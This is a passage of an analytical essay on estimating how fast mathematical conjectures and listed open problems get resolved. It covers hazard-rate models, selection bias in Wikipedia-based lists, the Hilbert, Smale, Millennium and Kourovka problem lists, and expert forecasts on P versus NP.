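The four models' forecasts differ by a factor of three for the next ten years and by a factor of about 100 for 300 years. The models fit about equally well because too few conjectures on the list are old enough for the differences to show.

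Hisano and Sornette concluded that there was too much change over time and too little data "to allow for a meaningful conclusion" about the rate at which mathematicians resolve conjectures. They said only that they could not reject a constant rate of 1% a year, and people who quote that figure often leave out their conclusion. They titled the journal version *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

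### Checking the 1% rate

The 1% rate can be checked without a simulation. The calculations that follow are new and do not come from Hisano and Sornette's paper.

Suppose the number of new conjectures grows at a rate a and every open conjecture has a hazard rate λ. After a long time, the number of open conjectures N also grows at the rate a. Each year λN of them are resolved, so mathematicians must be posing (a + λ)N new ones to keep the total growing. The share of all conjectures ever posed that have been solved is then

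λ/(a + λ).

In the trimmed data this share is 42/122, or 34%. With a = 0.02, that gives λ = 0.0105, which agrees with the simulation.

The same model fails a second check. The number of conjectures should fall with age at the rate a + λ, because fewer were posed in earlier years and some of those have since been solved. That rate is 0.03 a year, but the trimmed data follow a curve with a rate of 0.02. With 122 conjectures, the standard error on a rate of 0.03 is about 0.003, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

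A third of the list is solved, so a curve with a rate of 0.02 can't be taken at face value. It would mean that growth in new conjectures explains the whole decline and that mathematicians never solve anything. A growth rate of 1.3% and a hazard rate of 0.7% would satisfy both checks and give a half-life of 100 years instead of 69, but Hisano and Sornette measured growth of 2%.

A few very long waits may be responsible. The table by Kang and colleagues, which also draws on Wikipedia, likewise contains 42 waits of at least 20 years. Beyond those first 20 years, the median wait is 25.5 years and the mean is 54 years. If the waits followed an exponential distribution, the median would imply a rate of 2.7% a year and the mean 1.8%, when the two should agree. They differ because Kepler's conjecture took 387 years, Fermat's Last Theorem took 357, and the weak Goldbach conjecture (that every odd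 number above 5 is the sum of three primes) took 271. Hisano and Sornette also noted that about six solved conjectures departed clearly from their best model.

In Hisano and Sornette's graph, the curve with a rate of 0.02 is the limit set by the growth in new conjectures, and the rate they fitted to the trimmed data is 1%. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* misreads the 0.02 curve as a 2% yearly chance of a solution that fits the trimmed data better than 1%. The conflict with Gott's rule that Lipton and Regan found at 43 years depends on this misreading, but the one at 87 years does not, because it uses the 1% rate.

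### Why 41% should have been 11%

Hisano and Sornette ended by forecasting a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. They called the New Scientist estimate of 50% "rather optimistic" but of the right order of magnitude.

They said that the calculation combined the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but the 1% rate without any growth gives exactly the same result. *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* recounts that Cook introduced the P vs. NP problem in May 1971. By 2024, 53 years had passed. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution within 53 years is 1 − e^(−0.53), or 41%.

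The published 41% is the chance of a solution by 2024 that someone should have given in 1971. By January 2012 the problem had been open for 41 years, but under a constant hazard rate those years do not affect the chance of a later solution. Only the 12 years to 2024 count, and the chance of a solution in that time is 1 − e^(−0.12), or 11%. The model therefore implied an 89% chance that P versus NP would still be open in 2024, as it was, so the published figure makes the forecast look worse than the model behind it.

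### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, was interested in mathematics as a guide to open theoretical problems in AI. In 2014 it recorded when the conjectures it found on Wikipedia had been posed and when any of them had been resolved. In 2020 it marked those whose status had changed. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) reported that the share of conjectures still open after a given time closely followed an exponential decay with a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of an open conjecture being resolved each year.

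The survival curve came from the Kaplan–Meier method, which includes open conjectures and so avoids the main mistake in the New Scientist article. AI Impacts fitted an exponential to the curve with a weaker method, the spreadsheet function LOGEST, which takes the logarithm of each point and fits a straight line to the results. The slope of the line gives the hazard rate.

LOGEST gives every point equal weight, whether it rests on a hundred conjectures or two. Taking logarithms also makes a fall from 4% to 2% count as much as a fall from 100% to 50%, even though the data are thinnest near the bottom of the curve. Dividing the number of resolutions by the total years at risk avoids both problems.

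Suppose, for example, that half the conjectures in a group have a hazard rate of 3% a year and the other half 0.3%. Mathematicians resolve half of the group within 60 years, but a LOGEST fit to the survival curve at ages 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 gives a half-life of 156 years, because the slow conjectures determine most of the points. The error in the AI Impacts figure is probably smaller, since a Kaplan–Meier curve has more points at the ages when more conjectures are resolved.

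AI Impacts also had to leave out the last point, because the curve reached zero at 750 years and zero has no logarithm. Bergal remarks that the point seems to fit the exponential reasonably well anyway, since a half-life of 117 years would leave only about 1% of conjectures open by then. But a Kaplan–Meier curve always drops to zero if the conjecture observed for longest was resolved, whatever the hazard rate, so the point provides almost no evidence for an exponential. Bergal also warns that the oldest part of the curve contains few conjectures and could easily be inaccurate.

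This estimate differs only modestly from Hisano and Sornette's for short forecasts. Over ten years, an open conjecture has a 5.8% chance of being resolved if the half-life is 117 years, and 9.5% if it is 69 years. The difference is larger over 300 years, when 17% of conjectures would still be open with the longer half-life and 5% with the shorter. Both studies took their conjectures from Wikipedia, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation, and the same gaps in the list could have biased both results.

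### How conjectures get onto the list

If the hazard rate is the number of resolutions divided by the total years at risk, leaving out an open conjecture always makes the rate too high, because it removes years from the total but no resolutions. Leaving out a solved conjecture makes the rate too low if its wait was shorter than the average wait implied by the rate, and too high if it was longer.

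**Conjectures solved quickly** rarely become famous, so the estimated solution rate is too low. Hisano and Sornette thought the list probably missed many conjectures that took from a few years to a few decades to solve. Under their model, a list with 42 conjectures solved after at least 20 years should also have about 35 solved sooner, but theirs had only 18.

**Young open conjectures** are missing too, which makes the rate too high. For 80 open conjectures at least 20 years old, the model implies about 66 younger ones, but the list had four. Mathematicians had certainly posed more than that in 20 years. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) describes a collection of newly posed conjectures that language models picked out from recent mathematics papers. By 21 June 2026 it held 1,924 that the models classed as open, mostly from papers posted since early February. That is more than 20 times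 the number of open conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's list, which spans several centuries. Most of the new conjectures will never be famous, and some may be easy.

In Hisano and Sornette's data, the missing young conjectures had the larger effect. Without the 20-year cut-off, the solved share is 60/144 and the estimated rate is 1.4% a year, with a half-life of 49 years. If the hazard rate were constant and the list complete, the cut-off would not have changed the estimate. The cut-off was a sensible way to handle the missing conjectures, but it means the 1% rate applies only to conjectures that have already been open for 20 years.

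Conjectures solved long ago may drop off the list because people come to know them as theorems. Hisano and Sornette's formula for the number of solved conjectures reaches zero at about 1955, which suggests that the list had hardly any earlier solutions. If so, a conjecture posed in 1850 could appear as solved only if it was still open a century later. Its first hundred years then provide no information about the hazard rate, but they still count as years without a solution, which makes the estimate too low.

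This error could be large. The 61 conjectures listed by Kang and colleagues were open for a total of 3,336 years, but only 1,580 of those fell after 1960, when their list begins. Counting all the years would more than halve the estimated rate. For Hisano and Sornette's data, assuming that all 42 solutions came after 1955 raises the rate from 1.05% to about 1.5% a year and shortens the half-life to 45 years. AI Impacts' estimate would have the same problem if its list had the same gap, which may partly explain its longer half-life.

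Old conjectures that nobody solved can also be forgotten. Bergal suggests that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it. This pushes the estimate up and matters most for the oldest conjectures, where one or two forgotten problems could change the curve. Nobody has estimated how many unsolved conjectures have been forgotten.

Hisano and Sornette point out that a conjecture tends to enter a list of famous conjectures because many attempts to resolve it failed or because it played an important part in mathematics. A resolution rate estimated from such a list is therefore too low for conjectures in general, even if the list includes every famous one. Correcting for missing dates cannot fix this, because the easier conjectures are a different population.

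**Attention**, by contrast, may make the rate for famous conjectures too high to apply to a neglected problem, because more people work on a famous conjecture than on an obscure one of equal difficulty. Recent work with AI shows signs of this. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* notes that the open problems it examines in more detail overlap substantially with existing online collections, such as the one of Paul Erdős's problems.

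Refuted conjectures may lose their names and be forgotten, especially if someone found a counterexample quickly. Omitting them makes estimates of the overall rate of resolution too low. Kang and colleagues left out refutations, so their table cannot be used to estimate that rate. Hisano and Sornette included them, but only those that the Wikipedia list had kept.

These errors do not cancel predictably. Those that can be roughly quantified raise Hisano and Sornette's estimate from 1% to about 1.5%, while the slope of their curves lowers it to 0.7%. The random error from having only 42 solved and 80 open conjectures gives a 95% interval of about 0.7% to 1.5%. A larger list compiled in the same way would narrow that interval but would not make the estimate much more reliable.

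### Telling the models apart

The lists are good enough to rule out extreme rates for famous conjectures open for at least 20 years. At 5% a year, with 2% growth in new conjectures, mathematicians would have solved 71% of the trimmed list by 2012. At 0.1% a year, they would have solved 5%. They actually solved 34%, and none of the known gaps seems large enough to explain such differences. An average rate between 0.5% and 2% a year looks reasonable for the period before AI systems began solving old problems.

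It is much less clear whether that average falls with age. To find out, one would compare the hazard rate of conjectures a few decades old with that of conjectures more than 150 years old. Even on the slower of the two declines, only about nine of the 122 conjectures in the trimmed data would reach that age. The longest waits also fit the exponential worst. Researchers will find a constant hazard rate if they treat these waits as exceptions, but a falling one if they treat them as typical of hard problems.

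How long a conjecture stays open may also depend on how many mathematicians there are. There were very few during the first two centuries of Fermat's Last Theorem, which may explain its long wait as much as its difficulty does. The average hazard rate could stay flat even if the rate for each conjecture rose as the profession grew, because the easiest conjectures would be resolved and drop out. Separating the two effects would require a list of many conjectures of similar difficulty posed in different centuries, which nobody has.

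None of the studies recorded what mathematicians thought of each problem at the time. Lipton and Regan wonder whether a conjecture takes longer to resolve when experts are evenly divided on whether it is true. They know of polls on P versus NP, and the computer scientist Ryan Williams has published his own estimate of an 80% chance that P and NP are different, but there are few polls or estimates for other conjectures. Even a rough rating of difficulty, made when each conjecture was posed, would help to show whether the hazard rate falls for each problem or falls only overall, because the easier problems are solved first.

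The most serious gap in these studies is the first 20 years after a conjecture is posed, when the simple models disagree most. Hisano and Sornette discarded those years, and the AI Impacts curve covers them only for conjectures that later became well known.

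## Problem lists followed forward from publication

A list of open problems published on a known date avoids much of the selection bias in the Wikipedia-based studies, because its author chooses the entries before anyone knows how they will turn out. For example, Max Dehn solved the third of David Hilbert's 23 problems in 1900, the year Hilbert posed them. A study that follows Hilbert's list includes that problem, whereas someone compiling famous conjectures a century later might well have left it out.

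The count of years has to start when the list was published, not when each problem was first posed. The Riemann hypothesis was 141 years old when the Clay Mathematics Institute put it on a list in 2000. As with the old conjectures in the Wikipedia studies, those earlier years are not evidence of how fast listed problems are solved.

A list published in advance can still be unrepresentative of conjectures in general. According to the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), each of the prize problems "had defied all attempts to resolve it over many years". Edmund Landau called the four problems he listed in 1912 "unattackable at the present state of mathematics". Lists like these show how fast mathematicians resolve problems that have already defeated experts, but they are weak evidence about new conjectures. Some entries are also too vague for anyone to say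 whether they have been solved.

### The Millennium Prize Problems

On 24 May 2000 the Clay Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Mathematicians have resolved three of them, two with the help of AI.

| Problem | What it asks | Status on 5 December 2026 | Years open since listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré | Is every finite, edgeless three-dimensional space in which loops shrink to a point a sphere? | Yes (2003) | 3.1 |
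| Navier–Stokes | Can a smooth fluid flow break down in finite time? | Yes (September 2026) | 26.3 |
| Riemann | Do the non-trivial zeros of a function that describes the primes all lie on one line? | Yes (November 2026) | 26.5 |
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check? | Open | 26.5 |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer | Does a function built from an elliptic curve show whether the curve has infinitely many rational points? | Open | 26.5 |
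| Hodge | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomials always come from smaller shapes of that kind? | Open | 26.5 |
| Yang–Mills | Is there a rigorous quantum theory of a kind used in particle physics whose lightest particle has positive mass? | Open | 26.5 |

The last column adds up to 161.9 problem-years. With three resolutions, the estimated hazard rate is

λ = 3/161.9 = 0.0185,

or about 1.9% a year, which gives a half-life of 37 years.

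Three resolutions are too few to estimate the rate precisely. There would be a 2.5% chance of three or more if the expected number over the whole period were 0.62, and the same chance of three or fewer if it were 8.77. Dividing those limits by 161.9 gives a 95% interval of 0.4% to 5.4% a year, or a half-life between 13 and 181 years.

By the end of 2024, one problem had been resolved in 150.7 problem-years. That is a rate of 0.7% a year (95% interval 0.02% to 3.7%), which implies a half-life of 104 years. Since then, two more have been resolved in about 11 problem-years, a rate of 18% a year (95% interval 2% to 64%).

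The resolution rate probably differs between the two periods. If it had been constant, the chance of at least two of the three resolutions falling in the last 7% of the problem-years would be about 1.4%. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because 2025 was chosen as the dividing line in light of what happened in 2026.

These counts use the date of the proof, not of the prize. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how mathematicians at OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, but the Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance. In its December statement, the institute called the announcement of the Riemann proof "a moment of enormous historic significance" and said it expected understanding the proof to be arduous. It has awarded only one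 prize, to Grigori Perelman in 2010 for the Poincaré conjecture, so counting prizes instead of proofs would give a rate of 0.6% a year.

### Smale's problems for the next century

Steve Smale published 18 problems in 1998, after Vladimir Arnold asked several mathematicians to suggest problems for the twenty-first century. Smale preferred precise statements, but two of the 18 are too vague to score. The eighth is to find a better model of how prices adjust in a market, and the last is about the limits of human and machine intelligence.

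Mathematicians had settled three of the other 16 by the end of 2024:

- In 2002 Warwick Tucker proved that a famous simple system of equations, the Lorenz system, really does behave chaotically.
- Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture followed in 2003.
- In 2016 a series of papers on solving polynomial equations efficiently in the average case reached its last step.

Four more resolutions came in 2026. Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on 20 July. On 20 November he announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and, with Tristan Buckmaster, a solution to Smale's version of the Navier–Stokes problem. Four days later OpenAI posted a solution to Smale's ninth problem, which asks for an especially efficient method for linear programming, the task of finding the best outcome under linear constraints.

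Some of these dates depend on how the problem is worded. Clay's version of the Navier–Stokes problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, so OpenAI's September result settled it. Smale's version has no outside force and stayed open for another ten weeks. The Jacobian counterexample works in three or more variables, which refutes the conjecture as Smale stated it, but the two-variable case is still open. Smale's eleventh problem counts as open because mathematicians have settled only one of its two parts.

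For lists where the sources give only a year, the calculations place each event in the middle of that year. On this basis, three of Smale's 16 problems were resolved in 372 problem-years by the end of 2024, or 0.8% a year (95% interval 0.2% to 2.4%). By December 2026, seven had been resolved in 396 problem-years, or 1.8% a year. Even at a rate of 2.4% a year, the chance of four or more resolutions in 2025 and 2026 would be only about 1 in 300.

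Poincaré, Riemann, Navier–Stokes and P versus NP are on both Smale's list and Clay's list of Millennium problems, and every resolution on Clay's list also appears on Smale's. Smale's list therefore can't independently confirm the rise seen in the Millennium problems.

### Hilbert's 23 problems

Hilbert's list covers a much longer period, but it is harder to score because the fourth and twenty-third problems are too vague to be judged solved or unsolved. In the fourth, Hilbert called for a study of geometries in which straight lines are the shortest paths, and in the twenty-third, for further development of the calculus of variations.

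Of the other 21, mathematicians have clearly settled ten. This includes the continuum hypothesis, which they showed the standard axioms cannot decide. Five are clearly open, and the status of the remaining six depends on how one reads them:

- The second asks for a proof that arithmetic is free of contradictions. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that arithmetic cannot provide one for itself, and Gerhard Gentzen gave one in 1936 using a further assumption. Mathematicians disagree on whether this is what Hilbert wanted.
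- The fifth depends on what "continuous group" means. Andrew Gleason settled one reading in 1953, and another is still open.
- The sixth asks for an axiomatic treatment of physics, which mathematicians have achieved for probability but not for physics as a whole.
- The eighth combines the Riemann hypothesis with other questions about primes, including Goldbach's conjecture, so the proof of 2026 settled only part of it.
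- The thirteenth concerns equations of the seventh degree. Its answer has been known since 1957 if continuous functions are allowed, but not if the functions must be algebraic.
- The fifteenth asks for a rigorous basis for a nineteenth-century method of counting geometric figures, and mathematicians disagree on whether recent work completes it.

If all six count as open, there were ten resolutions in 1,890 problem-years by the end of 2024, or 0.5% a year. Accepting the proposed solutions to the second, fifth, thirteenth and fifteenth problems raises the total to 14 and the rate to 0.8%. The choice of reading changes the estimate by about 60%, although everyone agrees on what mathematicians have proved.

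The strict count fits a constant rate well. Hilbert's problems had a hazard rate of 0.53% a year up to the end of 1962 and 0.52% from then until December 2026, even though the profession had grown enormously. The close match is partly luck. Moving the dividing line one year later puts Paul Cohen's 1963 result on the continuum hypothesis in the first period and changes the rates to 0.6% and 0.4%.

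Some of Hilbert's problems were also resolved in a form he had not asked for. The tenth problem was to find a procedure for deciding whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. A forecast of when someone would find the procedure could never have come true, even though the problem was resolved after 70 years.

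### The Kourovka Notebook

The lists so far contain too few problems to estimate proportions well. The Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open problems in group theory (the study of symmetries and other reversible operations), has many more. Mathematicians proposed it at a meeting in Kourovka in February 1965, and new issues have appeared every two to four years since.

*Unsolved Problems in Group Theory. The Kourovka Notebook* (Khukhro and Mazurov, 2014, updated through 2026) reports that mathematicians have solved more than three quarters of the problems from its first two issues. Each problem keeps its number permanently, and solved problems eventually move to an archive, so the gaps in the numbering show roughly how many have been solved.

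| Issue | Highest number still in the main list | Still open | Share settled | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (1965) | 87 | 20 | 77% | 2.4% |
| Second (1966) | 84 | 19 | 77% | 2.5% |
| Third (1969) | 60 | 15 | 75% | 2.4% |

The rates in the table assume a constant hazard, because the numbering shows how many problems closed but not when. For the first issue, 20 of 87 problems remain after 61.8 years, so λ = −ln(20/87)/61.8 = 0.024 per year, with a 95% interval of about 0.018 to 0.030. These figures are approximate for two reasons. An issue may have contained higher-numbered problems that have since been solved, which would raise the rate. The editors also occasionally removed a problem because it was badly posed or no longer relevant, which would lower it.

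A rate of 2.4% a year gives a half-life of 29 years, compared with 69 for the famous conjectures Hisano and Sornette studied. One would expect this difference if famous conjectures are unusually hard. The Notebook's problems come from more than 500 authors, and most of the problems never became well known outside group theory.

Some of them may also stay open for a long time because few people have tried to solve them. *On Some More Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) presents solutions found with AI assistance, several of which needed only a finite computer search, a suitable reference or a short argument.

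Many entries are also open-ended. Of the 20 still open from the first issue, ten are requests for something like a description, a classification or a set of conditions, rather than yes-or-no questions. When Ralf Stephan prepared the first issue's problems for a collection of formal conjectures, entries of the form "Describe XY" had no precise question to formalise, so he asked Google's AI model Gemini to suggest one (Stephan and Firsching 2026, *Kourovka*). Solving the suggested question would not necessarily solve the original problem. Leaving out the ten open-ended entries would raise the first issue's rate to at most 3.3%. The rate would rise less if some of the solved problems were open-ended too.

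The Notebook also allows a weak test of whether old problems get harder to solve. Khukhro and Mazurov list solutions found since the 2022 issue beside the original problems. Of the 58 entries from the first three issues that were open in 2022, mathematicians resolved one by the end of 2024. That is about 0.7% a year, well below the long-run rate of 2.4%, as expected if the easier problems had already been solved. But even if the rate had stayed at 2.4%, there would be a 14% chance of one resolution or none.

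Three more of those entries closed in 2026, all with solutions found by AI. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (van Doorn, Judin and colleagues, 2026) describes one of them, a 1969 question about whether a group can have more than one, but only finitely many, of a certain kind of largest subgroup. The AI system Aristotle constructed a group with exactly two. The editors still count as open two problems in the third issue whose AI solutions mathematicians have not yet confirmed. Counting them as solved would raise that issue's rate from 2.4% to 2.7%.

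New problems have also begun to close within months. The 2026 issue added 150. Van Doorn and colleagues report solutions to four of them, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes how M. Lackenby resolved another while working with an AI system. At least five of the 150, or 3.3%, closed in their first year. The lists of famous problems can't provide this kind of evidence, because most of their entries were already decades old when they were listed.

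### Thurston's questions and Landau's problems

William Thurston published 24 questions in 1982, mostly about three-dimensional spaces. They grew out of his geometrization conjecture, which proposes that every three-dimensional space of finite size and without an edge can be cut into pieces that each have one of eight types of geometry. Three of the questions are requests for software, and it is hard to say when those are finished. Mathematicians had resolved 19 of the other 21 by 2013.

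None of Landau's four problems has been resolved since 1912. They ask whether:

- every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture);
- infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2;
- there is always a prime between consecutive square numbers;
- infinitely many primes are one more than a square.

The table compares the six lists. The Kourovka row is based on the share of problems still open, and the other rows are based on resolutions divided by problem-years. Disputed Hilbert problems count as open.

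| List | Problems scored (left out as too vague) | Settled by end of 2024 | Settled by December 2026 | Yearly rate to end of 2024 | Yearly rate to December 2026 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert, 1900 | 21 (2) | 10 | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% (0.3–1.0%) |
| Landau, 1912 | 4 (0) | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% (0–0.8%) |
| Kourovka, first issue, 1965 | about 87 (none removed) | 67 | 67 | 2.5% | 2.4% (1.8–3.0%) |
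| Thurston, 1982 | 21 (3) | 19 | 19 | 3.3% | 3.3% (2.0–5.1%) |
| Smale, 1998 | 16 (2) | 3 | 7 | 0.8% | 1.8% (0.7–3.6%) |
| Clay, 2000 | 7 (0) | 1 | 3 | 0.7% | 1.9% (0.4–5.4%) |

The gap between Thurston's list and Landau's exists partly because Thurston set out questions for a programme that was already making progress, while Landau picked problems that nobody knew how to approach. An expert's reason for listing a problem therefore helps predict how long it will take to solve.

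The average rate for Thurston's questions was 3.3%, but progress was very uneven. The next table dates each question by the year mathematicians finished its last part.

| Period (mid-year to mid-year) | Questions resolved | Problem-years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1992 | 0 | 210 | 0% |
| 1992–2002 | 3 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 2002–2013 | 16 | 148 | 10.8% |
| 2013–2026 | 0 | 27 | 0% |

If each question had an independent 3.3% chance of being resolved each year, the chance of no resolutions in the first ten years would be about 0.1%. The rate rose as the programme developed, whereas in the models with easy and hard problems it falls from the start.

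The resolutions came in clusters because one result often answered several questions. Perelman's 2003 proof of the geometrization conjecture answered the first question and settled the Poincaré conjecture, which was on Smale's and Clay's lists. In 2004 mathematicians proved that certain infinite spaces have a simple structure far from their centre, which answered questions 9 and 10. A theorem classifying those spaces answered questions 11 and 12. Ian Agol, building on work by Daniel Wise, answered questions 15 to 18 in 2012 and 2013. These four advances account for nine of the 19 resolutions. The two questions still open involve number theory, so progress in geometry alone may not be enough to answer them.

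Clustered resolutions make the intervals in the comparison table too narrow, because the calculation treats every resolution as independent. Grouping the nine resolutions by the advance that produced them increases the standard error of Thurston's rate by about 36%. The true increase is probably larger, since the other ten also drew on shared methods.

Shared obstacles can keep a group of problems open together. In 1966 Chen Jingrun showed that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 has at most two prime factors. Chen also proved that every large enough even number is the sum of a prime and a number with at most two prime factors. Henryk Iwaniec later proved that infinitely many numbers of the form n² + 1 have at most two prime factors. These are partial results on three of Landau's four problems, and all three fall short in the same way, by allowing a product of two primes where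 the problem requires a prime.

This affects how much we can infer about the usual rate from Landau's list. If each problem had an independent 1% chance of being resolved every year, the chance that all four would still be open after 114 years would be 1%. If all four depended on the same missing idea, and that idea had a 1% chance of arriving each year, the chance would be 32%. Landau's list is therefore strong evidence against a 1% rate if the problems are independent, but hardly any evidence against it if they all depend on one idea.

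Dependence between problems also affects how to forecast progress across a whole field. Suppose ten problems each have a 10% chance of being resolved in the next decade. The expected number of resolutions is one, whether or not the problems are related. If they are independent, there is a 35% chance that none is resolved. If they all depend on one idea, there is a 90% chance that none is resolved and a 10% chance that all ten are.

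Thurston's questions show how badly a forecast can go wrong if it ignores this. In 1992, with no resolutions in 210 problem-years, the usual calculation would have put the rate below 1.8% a year with 95% confidence, but the actual rate over the next 21 years was 5.6%. A forecast made in 2013 by projecting the surge's 10.8% rate forward would have given the last two questions about a 5% chance of both staying open until the end of 2026, as they have.

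## Predictions made in advance and how they did

People who publish lists of open problems rarely say when they expect answers. Some forecasters have named dates, and the AI results of 2026 make it possible to score many more of their predictions.

### Hilbert's ranking

According to a well-known story, Hilbert ranked three problems in a 1919 lecture by how soon he expected mathematicians to solve them, and he got the order exactly backwards. One of the problems was to show that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it does not solve any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients.

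| Problem | Who Hilbert thought would see a proof | Proved | Years after the lecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Hilbert himself | 2026 | 107 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Perhaps the youngest people in the room | 1995 | 76 |
| Transcendence of 2^√2 | Nobody in the room | 1930 | 11 |

The story depends on the memory of one person, Carl Ludwig Siegel, who heard the lecture as a student. Constance Reid reported his recollection in her 1970 biography of Hilbert. Wikipedia's *Hilbert's seventh problem* includes only the remark that nobody in the hall would live to see a proof, and marks it as needing a citation. Hindsight could have shaped the part about 2^√2, but not the order of the other two problems, since both were still open in 1970.

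In Reid's account, Hilbert based his predictions on recent progress on the Riemann hypothesis and on his sense that Fermat's Last Theorem seemed to need entirely new methods. The progress was real, but it was a poor guide to how much work remained. The method needed for 2^√2 was found within ten years. Aleksandr Gelfond found a way to handle related numbers in 1929, and Rodion Kuzmin extended it the next year. Hilbert, who had thought nobody present would see that proof, lived until 1943. Platonic Realms' *Hilbert's Problems* credits Gelfond (1934) and Theodor Schneider (1935) with the general result, which settled Hilbert's seventh problem.

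One reversed ranking is weak evidence about experts in general, because a random ordering of three problems would be exactly backwards one time in six. Hilbert may also have been less hopeful about the Riemann hypothesis than the ranking suggests. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, repeats a more famous remark that if Hilbert woke after sleeping for a thousand years, his first question would be whether anyone had proved the hypothesis.

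### Three polls on P versus NP

The computer scientist William Gasarch has asked colleagues three times when someone will settle P versus NP. His first poll, reported in *The P=?NP Poll* (2002), received 100 replies, mostly from theorists. The second, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74*, had 152 respondents, and the third, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, had 124.

| Predicted date of resolution | Asked in 2001 | Asked in 2011 | Asked in 2018 |
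|---|---|---|---|
| By 2019 | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| 2020–2039 | 23 | 35 | 46 |
| 2040–2099 | 22 | 43 | 35 |
| 2100 or later, or "a long time" | 12 | 37 | 40 |
| Never | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Median answer | 2030s | 2060s | 2050s |

The last two columns are approximate. The published rows for 2011 leave out some respondents, and those for 2018 add up to 132 answers from 124 people.

Gasarch summarized the trend as 62% expecting a resolution by 2100 in the first poll, 53% in the second and 66% in the third, and was amazed by the rise because there had been little or no progress in between. But the 62% is a share of all 100 respondents, 21 of whom gave no date. Among those who answered the question it was 78%. The same calculation for the later polls gives 66% and 61% from the rows in the table, or 56% and 68% from Gasarch's printed totals. Respondents were less optimistic in both later polls than in the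 first, but it is unclear whether optimism recovered between 2011 and 2018. (The 2012 article also states that 63% expected a date after 2100. Its table shows 63 people, which is 41%.)

Some of the change between polls probably reflects who replied. Only 28 people answered both of the first two. In the third, 55% of the respondents who Gasarch knew had thought seriously about the problem expected an answer before 2100, compared with 69% of everyone else. A poll that reaches fewer specialists will therefore give more optimistic results.

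In 2001, 17 people predicted a resolution by 2019, including Juris Hartmanis (2012) and László Lovász (2017), and all of them were wrong. Eight more gave 2020 or 2025 in their published comments, so at least 25 of the 79 predictions (32%) have failed. This does not make the group too optimistic, because at a hazard rate of 1.5% a year, the chance of a resolution between 2001 and 2026 was 31%, and a sensible spread of guesses would put about that share in those years.

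Individual predictions look worse. Michael Sipser bet Len Adleman an ounce of gold in the mid-1970s that someone would solve the problem by the end of the century. After paying up, Sipser guessed that a solution would come around 2025 and declined to bet again. Jim Owings had also expected a solution by 2000, and Jeff Hirst remembered saying in the mid-1980s that it would come by 1990 "for sure". By the time of the first poll, Owings thought it would take more than 50 years, if it ever happened, and Hirst said 2100. People may be more likely to recount their failed predictions than their cautious ones, so these cases do not show how common such errors were.

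A few respondents' reasoning matched the simple models. Lance Fortnow wrote in the third poll that the answer follows a Poisson distribution, "so I'll always say 50 years in the future", as a constant hazard rate implies. Paul Beame noted in 2011 that the question was 40 years old and gave even odds that it would be resolved in the next 40 years, which is the estimate Gott's rule produces. He used similar reasoning for the Unique Games problem, a question about approximate solutions that was then about ten years old. He expected a much faster algorithm for it within a decade, but none appeared.

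Bob Tarjan gave the problem a half-life of 25 to 50 years but would not bet on a solution before 2100. These statements are inconsistent under a constant hazard rate, since a half-life of 50 years gives a 74% chance of a solution by 2100 and one of 25 years gives 93%. A single date or half-life can easily misrepresent what a forecaster would bet on.

### An unfinished test of Laplace's rule

In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*, Nuño Sempere set up a test of the rule on 206 conjectures from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, all open in November 2022. He left out combinatorial games, most conjectures about primes, and problems that lacked a Wikipedia entry detailed enough to date them. When problems were equivalent, he used the oldest version.

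Sempere applied the rule to each conjecture's age and simulated the whole list many times to find how many resolutions to expect. The table compares his 90% intervals with the average number that a constant hazard rate of 1% would produce.

| Years after November 2022 | Laplace's rule, 90% interval | Expected at 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6–16 | 6.1 |
| 5 | 11–24 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 23–40 | 19.6 |

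The middle of each interval implies that mathematicians resolve about 1.7% or 1.8% of open conjectures each year, nearly twice the rate that Hisano and Sornette fitted. Three years is too short to tell these rates apart. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 57% chance of at least six resolutions, a result that would look like a success for Laplace's rule. The ten-year count would be a better test if methods stayed the same.

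In the discussion under *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, one reader objected that the rule has no natural unit of time, so counting months instead of years should change the forecasts twelvefold. Sempere answered with the example of a conjecture posed 20 years ago, which the rule gives a 4.5% chance of being resolved in the next year with yearly trials and 4.8% with monthly ones. The reader withdrew the objection, explaining that they had thought all the conjectures were new.

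Another reader pointed out that the outcomes are likely to be correlated, making the experiment closer to one observation than to 206. Sempere agreed but still expected to learn something. This is the more serious objection because Sempere's intervals, like those for the problem lists, assume independent outcomes. If new tools tripled a 1% annual hazard rate across the list, the expected three-year count would rise from 6 to about 18, above the top of the interval.

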